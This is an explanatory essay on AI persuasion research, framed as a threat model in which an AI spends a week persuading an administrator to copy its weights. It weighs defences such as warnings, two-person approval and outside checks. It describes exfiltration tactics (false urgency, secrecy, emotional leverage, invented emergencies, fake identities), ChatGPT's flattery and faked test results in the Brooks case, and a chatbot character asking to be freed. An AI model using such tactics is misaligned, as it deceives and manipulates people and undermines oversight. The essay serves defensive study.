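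Suppose an AI persuades 30% of people about school lunches and 30% of the same people about space exploration. If there is no general trait of persuadability, it should persuade about 9% of them on both subjects (0.3 × 0.3). If persuadability is the only thing that matters, it should persuade the same 30% both times. If it persuaded 15% on both, the result would fall between these extremes, and someone persuaded on the first subject would have a 50% chance of being persuaded on the second, compared with about 21% for someone who wasn't.

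That would be useful to an AI, which could test the administrator on something harmless before asking for the files. But two policy questions are much more alike than a policy question and a serious breach of trust, so the correlation between giving in on a policy question and agreeing to the breach might be far lower.

The researchers would also have to rule out carelessness. Some people give different answers every time someone asks, which would make them look persuadable on every topic. One solution is to choose the AI's side at random. Careless people will move away from that side about as often as towards it, while persuadable people will follow the AI whichever side it takes.

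In the 1950s Irving Janis and Peter Field had high-school students read persuasive booklets on several unrelated subjects. Students who changed their minds about one subject tended to change their minds about others, but the relationship was weak. Psychologists have used statistical methods since the 1940s to find out whether suggestibility is one trait or several, and they still disagree.

The Italian study can't show whether some people are easier for an AI to persuade across topics, because each person had only one topic. The experiments by Jones and colleagues are better suited to this question, since each student discussed five questions and the data are public. Somebody could check whether students who gave in on the first question also gave in on the others, after allowing for how confident they were each time. But all five conversations took place in one sitting, so a tired or distracted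 student might give in repeatedly and be much more stubborn the following week.

### Fitting the message to the person

Even if nobody is easy to persuade in general, different people might respond to different approaches, so an AI could gain by working out which one suits its target. The most frequently cited figure for this comes from a debate experiment with 820 participants, led by Francesco Salvi. According to Carrillo and colleagues, GPT-4 raised the odds of opinion change by 81.7% compared with human debaters when it had basic demographic information about its opponent. For example, if a human would have moved 30% of people, the AI would have moved about 44%.

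That comparison was between an AI with personal information and a human, so part of the AI's lead could come from GPT-4 being a better debater rather than from tailoring. Measuring the value of the information requires comparing the same AI with and without it. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with much larger samples and found that tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale.

Fitting messages to personality has a mixed record too. Eder and colleagues cite several experiments in which written messages worked better when they matched readers' personalities, although the effects were small for political advertisements. In their own experiment, they randomly assigned participants to converse with a version of GPT-5 told to act as either an extravert or an introvert. Both versions moved opinions by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and matching the AI's personality to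 the participant's made no detectable difference.

Matching even had some unwelcome effects. Introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extraverts did, and were less satisfied with it. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may struggle to keep a conversation going. But the experiment varied only how introverted the AI's manner was, so it didn't test whether an anxious person responds better to reassurance, or an ambitious one to the prospect of fame.

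One small study did find a large benefit from a very different kind of personal data. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued aloud with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing virtual-reality headsets that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the AI received these measurements and adapted its tone to them. Participants then moved towards its position 53% of the time, compared with 26% when it had no measurements. The average shift was also 0.57 points larger on a seven-point scale.

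The measurements themselves may not have made the difference. When the AI received them, it was also told to work out how the person was feeling and choose a suitable tone. It also asked fewer questions in these conversations, so it may have been more persuasive just because it was more assertive. An AI that used the same assertive tone with everyone might have done as well. With only 24 people, the true difference in the average shift could be anywhere from almost nothing to about one point. The administrator isn't wearing a headset, so an AI that can only read her messages would have to guess her pulse from them.

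The weak results for tailoring fit well with Coppock's finding. Tailoring can help only if different things persuade different people. If the same strong evidence works best on nearly everyone, an AI gains little from knowing that its target is 50 and introverted. These results also count against the idea that an AI could persuade most people by combining the skills of every kind of human persuader, which assumes that people respond to very different approaches.

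But experimenters have mostly tailored arguments about public policy, where the same facts are available to everyone. When the AI wants a favour, a good reason to grant it may depend far more on the person. Someone whose father has a disease would care a great deal about an open place in a clinical trial for it, while most people would have no reason to. The father's illness is unrelated to the administrator's temperament, and an AI could learn about it in one message without any theory of personality.

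### Belief, knowledge and a bad week

What people already believe can be mistaken for temperament. The supporters who signed petitions after talking to an AI weren't necessarily more compliant than the opponents who didn't, since they needed less persuading. How firmly people hold a belief also matters, as the undergraduates' confidence showed. Neither is a general trait, because the same person can be certain about vaccines and have no opinion on interest rates.

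Knowledge affects which features of a message people respond to. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, argue that people who can recall little about a subject find it hard to judge whether an argument is valid, so they tend to rely on rules of thumb, such as whether the source seems to be an expert. If an AI's long lists of claims work partly by looking impressive, they should work best on these people. The administrator knows a lot about access rules but perhaps much less about the politics of open models, so the AI might do better to argue about politics.

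In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability started with more right answers but were no harder to persuade. However, only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments had hardly any real experts. Someone who has taken a physics course may also know nothing about the particular question. The result is a reason not to rely on general expertise to protect people from persuasion, but it doesn't show that an engineer who knows exactly why a rule exists would be as easy to persuade as one who doesn't.

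Loneliness is harder to classify because it lasts for decades in some people, while in others it starts with a divorce or a move to a new city and ends a year later. In McGuire's terms, it might raise both the chance that a person takes in a message and the chance that she yields to it. A lonely administrator has more reason to keep reading the AI's messages all week, so she takes in more of them, and she may yield more readily if she fears that refusing will end the conversation. A researcher who measured her loneliness only on the day of the experiment couldn't tell whether it was lasting or temporary.

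Stress can change from one hour to the next, and it doesn't always make people easier to persuade. In 1976 Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock played students arguments for higher tuition fees while some of them also had to track flashes on a screen. The distraction made weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less so, apparently because distracted students found it harder to argue back against the weak ones and to appreciate the strong ones. If stress uses up attention in the same way, a stressful week would help an AI that gives a poor excuse for copying the files more than one that gives a careful argument.

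A study that finds stressed people easier to persuade may therefore have picked up the effect of a bad month rather than of temperament. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure temperament once and stress every day, then see which predicts when a person gives in. The administrator's personality questionnaire score would be much the same on Tuesday as on Monday, but if her father went into hospital on Monday night, she might be less likely to notice that an order was forged.

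## People whose lives changed after long talks with a chatbot

In January 2023 a software engineer posted an account of how he had fallen in love with a character played by a chatbot the week before. He had studied AI safety for years, but he was also depressed and had just come out of a relationship. If one participant in a thousand reacted that strongly in an experiment, moving 80 points on a 100-point scale, the average would rise by less than a tenth of a point. Individual cases can reveal such reactions but can't show how common they are.

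### An engineer and his character

The engineer used Character.AI, a service on which people create characters by describing them. He described "Charlotte" as an AGI designed to be the ultimate girlfriend, where AGI means an AI with general abilities like a person's. He expected something silly, but they talked about philosophy over several days, often for hours without a break. He knew how language models work and had looked down on people who saw a mind in one, but he came to feel that he was talking to a person. His argument was that his own personality was just a story that his brain cells kept telling, so either he and Charlotte both existed or neither did.

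Charlotte repeatedly asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment. He answered that he couldn't free her because he had no access to the model's weights. He planned instead to train another model on their conversations, to recreate her with a better memory, and he imagined putting her in charge of a future AGI. He wrote afterwards that he might have been unable to resist releasing a real AGI.

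It ended when he restarted the conversation with the same description, and the new Charlotte boasted about manipulating people. He told her what had been happening to him, and she replied that people often fall in love with the idea of a perfect AI partner.

He never had the files, so nobody knows whether he would have released them. He also helped the AI seem convincing. When a reply made no sense, he generated others until he got a good one, and someone who read a transcript noticed that he changed the subject when an answer seemed off. Another reader thought he was deceiving himself on purpose, for the sake of the experience. An administrator who didn't want to be charmed would have no reason to cover up the AI's mistakes.

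### Allan Brooks and the new mathematics

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, went much further. The New York Times obtained his whole conversation with ChatGPT from May 2025, and DT Next reprinted its report as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks spent 300 hours on the conversation in 21 days, or more than 14 hours a day. He wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote over a million, in more than 5,000 exchanges.

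It began when his son showed him a video about pi and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He then said that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat for a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Within eight hours he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and it reassured him every time.

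Brooks came to believe he had found a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. ChatGPT claimed to have tested this successfully, but it had faked the result. It told him to warn people. He sent messages ChatGPT had drafted to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, and phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. He also skipped meals, slept less and let his work suffer.

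These acts required more of him than signing a petition would have, and he did them because of a false belief he had formed within days. But he thought he was preventing a disaster and might become rich, so he wasn't knowingly acting against his own interests. He also kept looking for outside opinions. When no expert confirmed his findings, he described them to Google's Gemini, which estimated the chance that they were true at close to zero. He confronted ChatGPT, which eventually replied that the story was false, and he stopped believing it.

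Most of Brooks's 300 hours of conversation were beyond the one week that the administrator's AI has. At his pace, though, a week would include 100 hours, and he was already taking the idea seriously on the first night.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the conversations of 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One discussed the drug DMT, mistaken psychiatric diagnoses and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church. This person wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. The case is anonymous, but journalists had confirmed the real-life events behind some of the 19 logs.

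The logs average about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person, in some cases over just a few months. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, and claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within its next three messages.

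Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to bring it up. Moore and colleagues included only logs that showed signs of delusion, so their figures can't show whether chatbots flatter these users more than other users.

### How a false belief can grow on both sides

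In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism for such cases, named after a psychiatric condition in which two people share and strengthen the same delusion. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them, so chatbots learn to agree. When a user offers an idea, the chatbot endorses it and adds something. The user becomes more confident and offers a bolder version, which influences the next reply because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. A user who comes to prefer the chatbot's company also sees less of the friends who might have objected.

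Dohnány and colleagues used the same language model to play both the user and the chatbot in 300 simulated conversations, and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because the model played both parts, the result is much weaker evidence about people than about how the model behaves.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same pattern in real conversations, apparently from the same 19 people. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted, and the improvement was far larger than chance could explain.

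Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker and lasted longer. The largest influence over time was the chatbot's on its own later replies. A delusional reply kept about a quarter of its effect on the chatbot after five more replies, but only about 1% of its effect on the user after five more user messages. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional replies roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

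So a user may introduce a false idea and the chatbot may then keep it going. This fits how the engineer's and Brooks's episodes ended, because both men got a different answer from a new conversation. It also fits a New York Times test in which versions of Gemini and Claude continued Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT from various points, and both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had.

These users might instead have become just as deluded whatever the chatbot wrote. People have built delusions around radio and television too, without the technology necessarily causing them. The analysis by Mehta and colleagues counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. For example, a user might hint that God has chosen him, but too vaguely for the researchers' labels to capture. If the chatbot then says outright that God has chosen him, and he says it next, the chatbot's message predicts his even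 if he was about to say it anyway. Mehta and colleagues accept that hidden causes could explain some of their results. An experiment that varied how chatbots responded to delusional people would provide better evidence, but they consider it unethical.

### A belief that nobody chose

Nothing in the reported conversation suggests that ChatGPT was trying to lead Brooks to a particular belief. They discussed mathematics because his son had shown him a video about pi, and a video about the pyramids might have led to a theory of the pyramids. An outcome like his is much easier to produce than the one in the administrator's case, because a flattering chatbot can lead a user to any of a huge number of false beliefs, and the user helps choose which. The administrator's AI has to get her to do one particular thing that she has strong reasons not to do.

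Suppose a flattering chatbot had a 5% chance of drawing a heavy user into some grand delusion, and one in 500 of those delusions would give the user a reason to copy a company's files. The chatbot would then have a one in 10,000 chance of getting the files from a particular administrator.

An AI with a goal could do better by praising only those of her ideas that led towards the files, such as a suspicion that her company was hiding something from the public, and ignoring the others. ChatGPT influenced what Brooks did as well as what he believed. Once he accepted that there was an emergency, he followed its instructions for dealing with it. ChatGPT apparently had no plan, so his case may be weak evidence about the limits of a more capable AI that had one.

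However, he was following instructions to tell as many important people as possible. An AI that needed secrecy would have had to keep him convinced while stopping him from contacting anyone, which is presumably harder.

### How many people this happens to

*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) defines AI-associated psychosis as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. The best-known figures measure something broader. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

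OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It looked for patterns such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

The figure of 560,000 includes people who were already ill when they opened ChatGPT, and *An Echo Chamber of One* points out that there is no way to tell how many of these episodes involve AI-associated delusions. It must also include some healthy people flagged by mistake. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system presumably misses some people too, so the true number could be higher or lower.

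We can't tell from a weekly figure how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, and about 29 million if they were different people each week.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026). At OpenAI's earlier estimated rate of 0.07%, 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania each week. But OpenAI said its estimates could change significantly as its methods and users changed, so that rate may no longer apply. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports of harm that a support group collected between August 2025 and February 2026. People chose whether to submit these reports, so nobody knows what share of users they represent.

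Chatbots have so many users that some would coincidentally develop psychosis during a long conversation. Psychotic disorders begin in very roughly one person in 4,000 each year, so about 200,000 of 800 million users would have a first episode each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would be heavy users, and their families might reasonably but wrongly blame the chatbot.

Even if chatbots caused every episode that OpenAI detected, only about one user in 1,400 would show signs in a given week. That rate is far too low to count as reliable persuasion, but it is an average over people who mostly ask for recipes or help with an email. If one user in 1,000 talked to ChatGPT as intensively as Brooks did, and all the episodes happened to those users, the rate in that group would be about 70%. Even that wouldn't show that long conversations are so dangerous, since some people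 may talk for 14 hours a day because they are already manic.

### Whether the people were already at risk

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) says that many of the reported cases involve people with existing mental health conditions. Dohnány and colleagues expect these people to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and people with psychiatric diagnoses are more often lonely. If these conditions explain nearly all the cases, the cases have little relevance to an administrator who is well.

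Among the 95 people who wrote about themselves in the reports collected by Morrin and colleagues, 52 (54.7%) reported a psychiatric diagnosis and 8 (8.4%) a psychotic disorder. Only 32.4% of all the reports mention an earlier mental illness, but this figure is misleading because about half the reports came from relatives, partners and friends, whose form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses.

An earlier psychotic disorder could greatly increase a person's risk even if most of the people harmed never had one. If 3% of all users had such a diagnosis, a share of 8.4% among the people harmed would mean that the diagnosis roughly tripled the odds of harm, but more than nine in ten of those harmed would not have had it. A company that kept people with a history of psychosis away from its model weights would therefore prevent few such episodes, and it would treat those people unfairly.

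Brooks's case shows how hard it is to say who was at risk. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of his conversation and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also thought his use of cannabis, which can cause psychosis, was significant. Brooks replied that he had smoked it for decades without trouble. His therapist didn't think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

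His friends' reactions are some evidence that illness wasn't the whole explanation. Several of them got drawn in too, and his best friend of 20 years told him he might be onto something. They weren't spending 14 hours a day with ChatGPT, but they were hearing about it from someone they trusted. None of them seems to have had the expertise to check the mathematics, so part of what happened may have been ordinary persuasion by an apparent expert.

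The cases are strong evidence that text can sometimes quickly change what a person believes and does, but only weak evidence that it could do so to almost anyone. Even if only vulnerable people react this way, an AI that can choose among many employees may still find one it can persuade. But most of the known cases came to light because something had gone badly wrong, and, as with the AI-box games, uneventful conversations mostly go unreported.

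### What came first

Morrin and colleagues found that 56.8% of the reports described social isolation, 22.7% intensive use and 15.7% lost sleep. Isolation was much more common in reports from relatives and friends, whose form asked about it directly. The true share of people who lost sleep may be well above 15.7%, because some people wouldn't have thought to mention it.

Each of these could be a cause or a result of the long conversations. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot for company, the most common reason for use in these reports, and long hours with it leave less time for other people. Mania makes people sleep less and talk more, and losing sleep can also bring on mania. Brooks began to skip sleep after the conversation started, which suggests the conversation came first. But a manic episode could have begun that same week and turned a question about pi into a 300-hour conversation.

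The content of the delusions suggests that chatbots have some influence. Persecutory delusions are usually the most common kind in psychosis, but the reports described grandiose ones 1.7 times as often, as one would expect if flattering chatbots had shaped them. However, a chatbot could shape a delusion without causing the underlying illness. The difference may also arise because people with grandiose ideas find chatbots more rewarding to talk to than people who fear being watched do.

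Timing is another clue. Of the 86 reports that gave a date, most placed the start of the harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released an update that it later acknowledged was excessively flattering, though it withdrew the update within days. Around that time, it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. But growth in the number of users may also explain the timing, as may the fact that the support group started collecting these reports in August, when people were most likely to remember the previous few months.

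OpenAI is probably best placed to find out more, because it should know which users received the flattering version and when. If signs of mania rose among those users that week and fell after OpenAI withdrew the update, while other users showed no change, that would be good evidence that the chatbot was a cause.

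## What makes the same person harder to persuade

Allan Brooks spent three weeks on his new mathematics and stopped believing in it after he described it to a second chatbot, though his temperament can't have changed much that day. The administrator's chance of giving in may also depend on things she or her company could change before the week begins, such as what she knows about the AI, whether she has already decided how to answer it, and whom she can ask for advice.

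### Warnings

The easiest protection is to warn her about the AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested several warnings on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants had three exchanges with ChatGPT, which had been told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

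Beforehand, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of them also read true details about the political donations of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The version of the warning without Altman reduced persuasion by 23%, and the neutral notice had no detectable effect.

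Even the strongest warning left almost three-quarters of the persuasion in place. Among people who had read minutes earlier that ChatGPT was biased against their side, 22.1% completely gave up their belief, compared with 34.4% without the warning. If the warning made nobody easier to persuade, it kept about 36% of the people who would otherwise have given up their belief from doing so. But the AI was right, at least according to most economists, so the warning also kept people from accepting a sound argument. A company that taught its administrator to distrust everything an AI wrote would likewise lose some good advice.

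A more general warning seems to have worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's view, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle.

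The warning cut the average change in attitudes by 48.1% (95% interval: 36.8% to 59.5%) and did not significantly reduce trust in AI. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would take made no detectable difference. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The reduction looks smaller in points. People who saw no warning moved by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that by about 2, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The figures don't contradict each other, because the calculations weight conversations differently and the 8 points could be anything from 0.5 to 16. But the difference is a reason not to rely too heavily on "one-half".

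These figures may understate how well the warning worked. Neither experiment had a group that talked about something unrelated, so some of the 8 points may come from people with strong opinions giving milder answers the second time. A warning can't prevent that kind of change, so if it accounts for part of the 8 points, the warning removed a larger share of the actual persuasion.

This general warning worked even though the neutral notice in the other experiment did not. The reason may be that Orchinik and Rand's warning was about motives, while the neutral notice was about unintended bias. People may argue harder with an AI if they think somebody has set it up to persuade them. But the topics also differed, and in the study where people wrote about issues such as the death penalty, telling them about the AI's bias didn't reduce its influence.

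Training may also make a person harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training, and this made AI less persuasive in the situations tested. They did not simply reject whatever the AI recommended. It is unclear why the exercise worked, because the participants' own ratings of their AI literacy and trust did not fully explain the effect.

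A warning that halves the effect of one conversation may do much less over a week. Suppose each of seven daily conversations has an independent 28% chance of getting the administrator to copy the files. The AI would then have about a 90% chance of succeeding during the week. If a warning cut the daily chance to 14%, the weekly chance would still be about 65%. This assumes that the warning keeps working all week, but in both experiments people read it just before a single short conversation. An administrator who sees the same notice every morning may stop reading it.

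Warnings may also change what people think of an AI more than what they do. Wei and colleagues note that, in earlier research, telling people that AI had produced something often changed how they rated it more than what they selected or shared. A warned administrator might therefore trust the AI less and still do what it asked.

### Knowing that it is an AI

Knowing that she is talking to an AI may not make her harder to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which this knowledge made people easier to persuade, which Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that always argued against their initial view. Some knew they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to a person.

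People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks they argued less because people enjoy changing someone's mind but see little point in trying to change an AI's. In pilot studies, many participants described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, which makes them more sure of it, so people who see no point in arguing are easier to persuade.

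If this is right, the AI should lose its advantage when people have a reason to argue or can't argue at all. Tomaino reports that participants argued more, and the advantage shrank, when researchers told them the AI could change its mind or gave them the goal of persuading it. The AI also lost its advantage when participants read a single message they couldn't answer.

Other research partly supports this. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political message when they believed an AI had sent it, but people can be open to a message without accepting it. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind*, researchers describe their own study, which found little evidence that messages were persuasive because they came from an AI. The effect may therefore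 depend on the kind of conversation. It could also be smaller for a request to copy model weights than for a question about exercise, because the administrator has strong reasons to object whoever is asking.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's results fit Tomaino's explanation. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive of what ChatGPT wrote. Arguing may have made them harder to persuade, or they may have argued more because they were unconvinced.

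Over a week, though, arguing has a disadvantage, because every objection gives the AI something to answer the next day. Arguing may not get the AI to reconsider, either. According to MIT Sloan, when consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged a language model's suggestions for a business case, the model defended its original answer harder the more they pushed.

### Deciding beforehand to refuse

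A gatekeeper in an AI-box game doesn't have to argue. She can decide before the game to answer every message with some version of "That may be true, but I won't release you" until time runs out. The quality of the AI's arguments then doesn't matter, because she never considers whether they are right. Tomaino's participants also argued less, but they listened.

It is also different from being confident, because someone who expects to win every argument can still be persuaded when she loses one. Datawitch and the writer who let bettors lobby him both expected to hold out, but they considered what people said, and both gave in.

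The strategy suits the game because the gatekeeper knows in advance exactly what the AI will ask for, only one act counts as giving in, and refusing harms nobody. No real patient dies if she turns down a cure for cancer, and the worst she faces is a few boring hours.

The administrator may lose much more by refusing. Suppose the AI has spent the week working on a treatment for her father, and on Saturday it writes that the company will delete it and the unfinished treatment that evening unless she copies its weights. If she refuses without considering this, she may lose a treatment that could have helped him.

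A fixed refusal still makes sense if such stories are almost always false. Suppose one in 200 is true. Copying the files would then be the better choice on average only if refusing a true story did more than 199 times as much harm as acting on a false one. But an AI that wanted the files could invent a harm that large. This is a strong argument for not weighing each story, even though a fixed refusal will occasionally be a terrible mistake. The company could reduce that risk by giving her an emergency contact who can check the story.

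A decision to refuse is also useless if the administrator doesn't recognise when to apply it. She may have resolved never to release an AI, but the request might look like a routine backup, or like one more small change after several she has already made. If the persuasion is covert, she may not know there is anything to resist.

She would do better to make a rule about the act than about persuasion. For example, she could decide that no file leaves the company until her manager has approved it in person, whoever asks and whatever the reason. This rule would work even if she didn't notice that anyone was trying to persuade her. It would fail only if she didn't realise that a file was leaving, or if the AI had also persuaded her manager.

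Even a good rule protects only her actions, and six days of argument might convince her that the rule is wrong. If it's a private resolution, she could then break it without telling anyone. A rule that the company enforces, for example by requiring a second person's approval, still applies if she changes her mind.

### What she can do with a week

Unlike a gatekeeper in the AI-box game, the administrator can use the week to sleep on a request, look things up and talk to people.

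Sleep alone probably won't undo much of the persuasion, since changed opinions seem to fade by only about 3% a day. Waiting overnight should help more if she was about to act because she was tired, flattered or frightened, because those feelings can pass much faster than a changed opinion fades.

Her old views may also return as she goes back to her ordinary life. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that people who are persuaded one way will usually be exposed to persuasion the other way too, and that whatever first led them to a belief is likely to influence them again. He has elections in mind, where both sides campaign. The administrator hears no opposing campaign, but her colleagues and the company's rules remind her every working day why she shouldn't copy the files. These reminders would help her less if she worked alone at home and talked mostly to the AI.

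Checking the AI's claims could be a very effective way to resist persuasion. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that chatbots in the British experiments tended to become less accurate as they packed more information into their arguments. If an AI made 37 claims in one conversation and each took five minutes to check, checking them all would take her about three hours, but a sample might be enough. If 38% of the claims were false, as with one version of GPT-4o told to concentrate on facts, checking five at random would turn up at least one false claim about 91% of the time.

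Checking an AI's claims works only against an AI that often gets things wrong or lies. An AI that makes only true claims but leaves out the evidence against its position would pass every check. The person would have to look for what it omitted, which takes more time and knowledge.

She should also check the AI's claims outside the chat. MIT Sloan recommends that organisations teach employees to do this. Brooks's experience supports it, since his reality checks failed until he tried a different chatbot.

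Another person can help with both problems, by noticing what the AI left out and by being harder for it to influence. Suppose a false story would convince 30% of her colleagues, and she would act on it only if two of them agreed with it. If they judged it independently, both would agree 9% of the time. Their judgments might not be independent, though, if both heard the story from her after it had convinced her. This is how several of Brooks's friends were drawn in. She would get a better second opinion by showing the AI's actual messages to a colleague, ideally one who knows the subject.

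Getting her to ask a colleague may be the hardest part. The AI can't prevent her from doing so, but it can tell her that the matter is urgent or secret, or encourage her to feel embarrassed about how much she has told it. A company could teach its staff to treat any request for secrecy or haste as a reason to ask someone. It could also promise not to punish them for what they wrote to the AI before reporting it.

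Researchers could test how much a delay before answering protects people from persuasion. An AI could make the same slightly inconvenient request of everyone, with some people randomly assigned to answer immediately and others to wait a day. Half of those who waited could discuss the request with a friend, while the rest would agree not to. Comparing the three groups would show whether delay helps people resist by itself or only when they use it to get advice.

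The people she consults also have to be real, because an AI that can contact her under several names can supply both the request and the second opinion. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project (the person who decides which changes go into freely shared software), and that the maintainer refused. One refusal doesn't show how often such pressure works, and refusing may have had few consequences for the maintainer. But the administrator can ask colleagues in person, which is harder for someone who deals with most contributors online.
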